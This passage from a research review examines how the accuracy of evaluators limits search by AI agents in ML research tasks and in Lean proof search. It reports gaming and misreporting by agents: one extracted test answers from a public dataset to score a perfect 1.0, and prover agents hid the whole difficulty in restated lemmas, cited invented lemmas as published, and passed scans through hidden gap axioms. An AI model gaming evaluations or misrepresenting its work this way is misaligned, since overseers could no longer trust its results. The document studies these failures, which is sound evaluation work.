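| Single-response operators instead of agents that debug as they go | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |

At 72 hours, self-scoring lowered the average by 19.7 points (18.4 in the paper's text), more than any other change. Replacing evolutionary search with independent attempts lowered it by 10.8 points. Each average has a standard error of about 3.5 to 4.3 points, so the evaluation procedure clearly matters, but the difference between the two effects is only about 1.6 standard errors. Two more days of search added nothing with self-scoring but added 4.2 points with the new procedure, even though the agent trained its models on 20% less data under that procedure.

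In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) estimate how close a validation score comes to an oracle when the scoring is fixed in this way. Training a model can take hours, so their agent proposes 15 programs at a time and runs only one. They used the *AIRA_2* scoring procedure and varied how the agent chose which program to run, on 20 research tasks with ten runs each. A score of 1 matches the best published result.

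| How the agent chooses among 15 programs | Average score | Headroom captured |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 0% |
| A language model reads the programs and earlier results | 0.711 | 36% |
| The same, after five-minute pilot experiments | 0.729 | 60% |
| Validation score of all 15 | 0.748 | 85% |
| Test score of all 15 | 0.759 | 100% |

The last two rows are upper bounds, because the time spent running the rejected programs didn't count toward the agent's 24 hours. The validation score captured most of the possible improvement, so a more accurate measurement could add little. The harder problem was predicting that measurement with little compute. In a separate test on pairs of programs, judges that only read the code had an accuracy of 65% to 67%, compared with 79% after five-minute pilots and 84% after pilots of up to four hours. Foster and colleagues also tried having a language model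 choose the final submission and found no significant improvement over the validation score.

### Noise or overfitting?

Toledo and colleagues described the late decline as overfitting, meaning that the search had adapted to its validation examples. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute it to noisy evaluation. They reproduced the decline when agents scored their own programs, and it disappeared when the scoring was fixed. If the search had been overfitting to the fixed examples, using those examples to choose the submission should have led to worse test results as the search went on. Test results kept improving, and choosing with examples the search had not used made little difference.

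This is good evidence that overfitting wasn't the main problem in searches of up to 72 hours. It doesn't show which part of the old procedure caused the problem, because the team changed the data split, the hidden labels and the scoring program together. The small effect of the separate selection set suggests that the consistent outside scoring accounted for most of the improvement. The team expects that real overfitting could appear with more computation.

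Statistical theory makes the absence of overfitting surprising, since an agent that adapts to hundreds of validation results could in principle fit their accidents. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, propose that successful strategies are too simple to contain much information about the validation set. Suppose the final model depends on the validation data only through a message chosen from M possible ones. With probability 1 − δ, the gap between the model's validation accuracy and its true accuracy is then at most

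√(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of validation examples. The gap grows very slowly with M. In one of their settings, an agent submits up to 50 models, and the only feedback is whether each one beats the best so far. By the seventh improvement there are about 14 million possible histories of feedback. With 5,000 examples, the bound is 4.7 points, compared with 2.4 at the first improvement.

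Bertran and colleagues tested the idea on eight datasets, with Claude Opus running the agents. One agent searched with ordinary numerical scores. A second summarised the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens, covering choices such as the type of model and the batch size. A third, with no access to the validation set or the first agent's code, rebuilt the model from that summary and the training data. The rebuilt model came within 5% of the original validation result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 points where the search had improved. Without a summary, the third agent only matched the first agent's starting performance.

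In another experiment, one-bit feedback replaced the numerical scores. The agents did as well as before, or slightly better, on fresh data for all eight datasets. A research agent may therefore need much less detail from its evaluator than a numerical score provides, as long as the comparison with the current best is reliable.

To check that the test could fail, the team gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 points, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data. Rebuilding from a summary of up to 128 tokens failed at all 38 of these points and at only 6 of the other 64.

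The explanation rests more on these experiments than on the formula. For a 32-token summary, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 examples, the formula allows a gap of about 20 points. The formula also applies to the rebuilt model, not the original. The results support *AIRA_2*'s diagnosis, but they don't show that an agent can safely score itself, because the agents worked with at least 5,000 validation examples and couldn't alter the scoring.

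Even when scoring is consistent, a small validation set can lead to severe overfitting. In an experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to estimate a model's average score on 107 computer-use tasks from only 32 of them. It tuned its method on results from six models, and the researchers checked each version on a seventh. Over 34 versions, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error for the seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. One held-out model is limited evidence, but the agent had clearly fitted its method to the six.

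### Scores that reward the wrong thing

Fixed scoring doesn't help if an agent can obtain the answers. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran their system on 20 research tasks and beat the best published result on 11, but when they audited the programs, only six of the 11 were clean. On one task, a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the public dataset, extracted the test answers and built a lookup table. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with a published best of 0.78. The official test score, which served as the oracle, was itself misleading because copied answers earned as much credit as predicted ones.

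A scoring program can leak answers. In the first of two studies in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents improved a program that processes recordings of Quran recitation. The scoring program's report on failed cases included the expected answers, so scores could rise because of a better algorithm or more memorised answers. For the second study, the researchers removed the answers from the report and graded the final programs on 107 recordings that the agents hadn't used.

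### Search strategy under shared scoring

In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared six research agents that differed only in how they decided what to try next. All six used GPT-5.4, the same code editor and the same validation procedure, and had 100 steps on each of 18 research tasks. The benchmark, not the agent, chose the program with the best validation result and ran it once on test data.

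The most elaborate strategy, a four-stage tree search with a written journal, achieved an average improvement of 0.193 on a scale where 1 is the full range of the task's metric. A simple greedy agent, which keeps a change only if the validation score rises, averaged 0.192. A Monte Carlo tree search came joint last with 0.132. Strategy made a difference, but its complexity didn't predict how well an agent did. An earlier version, *FML-bench* (2025), found, on eight tasks, that agents exploring more broadly did better. In the new version, the variety of an agent's solutions had no measurable relationship with its results.

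Two of the 18 tasks, one on privacy and one on continual learning, account for about 80% of the greedy agent's average lead over Monte Carlo tree search. But Monte Carlo tree search also had the lowest rate of wins against other agents, so its poor result isn't due to those two tasks alone.

Zou and colleagues suggest that greedy search works well when many small changes help and stalls when few do. They built an agent that starts greedily and switches to several parallel branches when the validation score stops rising. It averaged 0.208 across 18 tasks, the highest of the seven agents. The team developed it after analysing the other six on the same tasks, so its small lead needs to be confirmed on new ones.

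## What still limits search when the success signal is exact

The best argument against the claim that evaluator accuracy limits search is that even a perfect evaluator fails when every attempt is wrong. For best-of-N, the success rate is a product:

success rate = coverage × selection rate

Coverage is the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt, and the selection rate is the share of those tasks on which the evaluator picks a correct attempt. An exact success signal raises the selection rate to 100% but doesn't change coverage.

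The table applies the formula to the two pools of attempts from which Kwok and colleagues' judge had to choose.

| Pool | Coverage | Selection rate, random pick | Selection rate, judge | Lost because no attempt was right | Lost because the judge chose wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 92.1% | 90.2% | 93.9% | 7.9 points | 5.6 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 84.4% | 90.2% | 92.7% | 15.6 points | 6.2 points |

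In both pools, a lack of correct attempts lowers the score more than bad choices by the judge. On SWE-bench Verified, full coverage would add 14.5 points if the judge kept its selection rate, while perfect selection would add 6.2. The 14.5-point figure is optimistic because tasks that the agents never solved would probably have few correct attempts to find.

The judge's 93% selection rate is also only slightly better than random selection would achieve. On tasks that the agents solved at least once, about nine in ten attempts were correct.

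### Larger pools and tree search

The split between the two kinds of loss depends on the pool of attempts. When Kwok and colleagues combined the attempts of every agent on the Terminal-Bench V2 leaderboard, coverage reached 98.9%, or all but one of the 89 tasks. Nearly every failure would then come from the evaluator choosing a wrong attempt from that pool, although no agent had improved. The pool's variety matters as well as its size. Two models that each solve 70% of tasks cover 70% between them if they solve the same tasks, but 91% if their successes are independent.

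However, a rare correct attempt is hard to pick out. Suppose one attempt in 200 is correct and the evaluator accepts correct attempts nine times as often as wrong ones. By the precision formula, only about 4% of the attempts it accepts are correct. To reach 90%, it would have to accept correct attempts about 1,800 times as often as wrong ones. Five attempts at such a task will almost always all be wrong, so the generator appears to be at fault, but a thousand will almost certainly include a correct one, so the fault then appears to lie with the evaluator for not picking it out.

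Tree search makes it even harder to separate the generator's failures from the evaluator's, because the scores also decide which attempts the agent makes. In the shop example, the agent might keep building on the overrated edit until the budget runs out and never read the display code. The tree would then contain no correct patch, and anyone who only counted correct patches would attribute the failure to the generator. It would be fairer to rerun the same generator with a better evaluator, or to let it continue from the branches that the search dropped.

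### An exact verdict can be a poor guide

According to *QLASS* (2025), which trains an evaluator for individual agent steps, most environments for language agents give little or no reward before the end of a task. WebShop, a simulated online store, gives a single reward between 0 and 1 when the attempt finishes. An evaluator that reports only success gives every branch a zero until some attempt succeeds. These ties hurt tree search in Chen and colleagues' oracle experiments and may have limited Koh and colleagues' web agent.

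Suppose an agent chooses among five actions at each of five steps, and only one of the 3,125 possible trajectories succeeds. An exact check at the end recognises that trajectory but gives no information about which trajectories to try, so the search needs 1,563 attempts on average to find it. With an accurate value function to score the five options at each step, the agent would find the solution after 25 evaluations.

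An agent can still use an exact check to estimate the value of an unfinished attempt by completing it many times, as Shen and colleagues' agent did. This takes a lot of computation in the hard cases where guidance matters most. If a state leads to success 1% of the time, the agent needs 299 continuations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. With fewer, it may not be able to tell the state from a hopeless one.

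The same difficulty arises in training. A common method samples a group of answers to each problem and rewards each answer relative to the others. If all of them are wrong, they earn equal rewards and the model learns nothing from that problem. Kwok and colleagues added a judge's inexact score of the reasoning to the exact reward, and Qwen3-8B reached a given accuracy on MATH in about 10% fewer training steps. The gain was larger for a simulated robot arm, which received a judge's estimate of its progress in addition to the exact reward. It reached a given success rate in about 1.8 times fewer simulator steps, and its final success rate rose from 69% to 76%.

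### How agents search for formal proofs

Formal mathematics is the clearest case in which an agent has an exact check while it works. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, definitions, theorems and proofs are all code. A proof consists of tactics, commands that replace the current goal with simpler ones, and is complete when no goals remain. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks every logical step. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", which closes a goal without proving it. Agents use it to save incomplete proofs, known as sketches.

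Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describe AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that works on open problems. Its full version searches as follows:

1. The user supplies a theorem in Lean with "sorry" in place of the proof.
2. A prover agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro reads some earlier sketches and edits one of them. Lean compiles the result after each turn and returns any errors.
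3. The prover can send an unproved goal to AlphaProof, a specialised theorem prover, which returns a proof, a proof that the goal is false, or a failure message.
4. Other agents, based on the cheaper Gemini 3.0 Flash, compare sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system turns these comparisons into Elo ratings, as in chess.
5. The search favours highly rated sketches but still tries neglected ones. It stops when a sketch contains no "sorry" and passes a final check.

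The ratings are necessary because Lean can check that a step is valid but not whether it brings a complete proof closer. The one gap left in a sketch might be a routine lemma or the entire problem. AlphaProof's disproofs are a useful exception, since they show with certainty that a particular subgoal cannot be proved.

When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the top-rated sketches from a sample of failed searches, they found that many had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Telling the agent not to do this didn't stop it. Other top-rated sketches relied on lemmas that the agent had made up but described as published results. The exact check kept these sketches from passing as proofs, but the misleading ratings still wasted search effort.

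Other provers also combine an exact check with an estimated guide. *Aristotle* (2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search with a learned value function. In *NanoProof* (2026), a trained critic predicts how many levels of proof remain below the current goal. *IneqAgent* (2026), which proves inequalities, puts the two kinds of evidence in a single score:

- 1 if the proof is complete
- 0 if Lean rejects it
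- λ × (a score based on Lean's output and features of the proof text) + (1 − λ) × (a language model's score) if it is valid but unfinished

Only the first two values are exact, and the search has to choose among proofs that have the third.

### What an accepted proof guarantees

Even the final check is exact only if the program that runs it is strict enough. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) audited every proof that compiled in its experiments. Some proofs from the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B contained no visible "sorry", so they passed the usual text scan, but still depended on the axiom that Lean uses for unproved gaps.

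*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) describes a stricter procedure. One isolated container compiles the agent's proof. Another replays it through a fresh copy of Lean's kernel, confirms that it proves the original statement, and allows only Lean's three standard axioms. The agent can't alter either container. The result still depends on the kernel, the checking program and the isolation of the containers.

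The choice of checking program made a small difference. The first program accepted 147 results from Claude Opus 4.8, and the second accepted 144. The second didn't confirm the results for five statements with an unusual defect, but it accepted two proofs that the first had run out of resources to check.

A harder problem is that the Lean statement may not mean what the mathematician intended. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of finding all positive integers k and n such that 7^k − 3^n divides k⁴ + n². The answer is k = 2 and n = 4, where 49 − 81 = −32 divides 16 + 16 = 32. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, where subtraction stops at zero, so 49 − 81 equals 0. The correct answer then fails the condition because 0 doesn't divide 32.

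If a true result is mistranslated into a false Lean statement, no valid proof of that statement can exist, and an agent that may also disprove statements could earn credit for refuting the true result. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as oracles. They consider wrongful rejections a minor problem because the agent can try again, and they say it is unclear whether a verifier ever rejects every correct solution in practice. A faulty statement causes every correct solution to be rejected, even when the checker works perfectly.

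The original mathematics can also be ambiguous. Two of the problems AlphaProof Nexus solved were about the "density" of a set of integers, and the agent first proved them for one meaning of the word. Mathematicians then changed the statements to specify "lower density" in one problem and "upper density" in the other, and the agent solved the new versions too.

Such errors are common enough to need regular auditing. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, 291 of which its maintainers have corrected. At least 83% of these errors came from the translation into Lean, and most of the others came from omissions or mistakes in the original text. The maintainers regularly run automated provers on the collection and inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, because an unexpected result often exposes a faulty statement.

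Search tends to find these faults for much the same reason that best-of-N finds overrated candidates. Adamczewski notes that wrongly translated conjectures are probably easier to resolve than correct ones. Suppose 15 of the 492 conjectures in that benchmark were faulty and the agent resolved 12 of those 15. Faulty conjectures would then make up 3% of the benchmark but 8% of the 147 reported successes.

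### Different generators under the same check

When systems share an exact check, differences in their results must come from the generator, the search or the budget. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran their full system on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it solved nine. A basic agent that repeatedly edits a proof and reads Lean's errors, with no ratings, shared sketches or AlphaProof, also solved all nine when given only those problems. The full system was two to five times cheaper on two of them but cost about twice as much on the others.

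The basic agent solved all nine problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro but none with either of two smaller Gemini models. AlphaProof also solved none when it ran its own tree search without a general language model. A strong generator was essential for these problems, and the full system's elaborate search mostly saved money on the hard ones. The choice of problems favours the full system, because the team picked the nine it had already solved.

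Adamczewski tested other models on the 492 conjectures about integer sequences that AlphaProof Nexus had attempted, using a simple agent with a command line, a text editor and a tool that showed its remaining budget. The agent could spend up to $50 per conjecture.

| System | Conjectures resolved |
|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus | 9% |
| Simple agent with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% |
| Simple agent with GPT-5.5 | 26% |
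| Simple agent with Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% |

The last three rows differ only in the model, and the gap between the first and last is 2.9 standard errors. The comparison with AlphaProof Nexus is harder to interpret because that system used both an older model and a different search. On a random subset of 100 conjectures, neither a more complex agent nor access to 476,000 mathematics papers improved results, but the share of conjectures resolved rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending.

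Search can still matter when the check is exact. Vamshi and Yang combined tree search with a model that splits proofs into subgoals and a critic that rates the subgoals. With the same number of proof attempts, their system solved 26 of the 659 university competition problems in PutnamBench, compared with 18 for independent attempts. But it left 96% of the problems unsolved, and *Formal Conjectures* reports that the strongest provers are close to solving the whole benchmark.

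### When the proposing model changes

In *LLMZERO*, Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a tree search to find ways to train a language model, and varied which other model proposed the training settings. Each node is a training run that continues from an earlier one with new settings, such as a different learning rate. A proposer agent studies the training curves and suggests the settings, and an early-stopper agent ends runs that look unlikely to beat the best so far. The search scores each run by the trained model's accuracy on validation questions.

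In one experiment, the system had 16 iterations to train the small model Qwen3-0.6B to answer multiple-choice questions about music theory. The same Claude model served as proposer and early stopper.

| Model guiding the search | Best validation accuracy | Test accuracy of that run |
|---|---|---|
| None (default training) | 52.0% | 44.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.0% | 39.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 55.5% |
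| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5% | 61.5% |

With 200 test questions, the 22-point difference between Haiku and Opus is about 4.5 standard errors, although results would probably vary more across repeated searches than this standard error suggests. None of Haiku's runs matched default training even on the validation questions, so a better final choice by validation score couldn't have made the search succeed.

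The proposals may not have been entirely to blame. The early stopper evaluates unfinished runs, and a weak one may have ended runs that would have done well. In a separate experiment with a larger model, removing the early stopper changed accuracy only from 82.2% to 82.8%, which suggests that it mainly saves computation. But that test used a strong Claude model, so it doesn't show how much damage a weak early stopper can do.

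The proposer also needs more than a score. When Fang and colleagues hid all the diagnostic measurements and gave both Opus agents only the reward, test accuracy fell from 61.5% to 49.5%. The reward was as accurate as before, but it didn't show why a run was going badly or what to change.

Some tasks were out of reach whatever the proposer did. Nine of the 19 kinds of task in a chemistry benchmark stayed at 0% under every training method tested. Many of these require the model to write a valid text code for a molecule, and Fang and colleagues believe the four-billion-parameter model couldn't do that.

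### Results that relied on the correct answers

Some early work on agents used an exact signal that no user would have. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined RCI (Kim and colleagues) and Reflexion (Shinn and colleagues), two methods in which a model reviews and revises its own answers. The published experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so a model could never change a right answer to a wrong one.

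Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They allowed up to two rounds of revision, with and without the correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping when correct | Revised twice without the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
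| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

All four gains became losses. These models are long obsolete, so the size of the losses matters less than the flaw in the method, which would inflate results for any model.

Random guessing shows how much the stopping rule contributes by itself. Each CommonSenseQA question has five options, so an agent that learns its answer is wrong and tries two of the other four at random will find the right one half the time. This would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by revising. It would raise GPT-4 from 82.0% to 91.0%, more than revision did.

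Tree search for agents inherited the practice of revealing whether each submitted answer is correct. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) tested its agent this way on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several Wikipedia pages. The paper gives two reasons for this setup: earlier work had done the same, and good feedback makes it possible to study how well an agent uses it.

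Results from searches that use the correct answers can still show what a generator can produce within a given budget, and they give an estimate of what a better evaluator might achieve. They can also compare search methods if every method gets the same feedback and the same number of attempts. The baseline is coverage, the score from sampling independently and using the correct answers to select among the samples. If a tree search with the same budget doesn't beat that score, its apparent gain over a single attempt comes from the answer key and the extra attempts.
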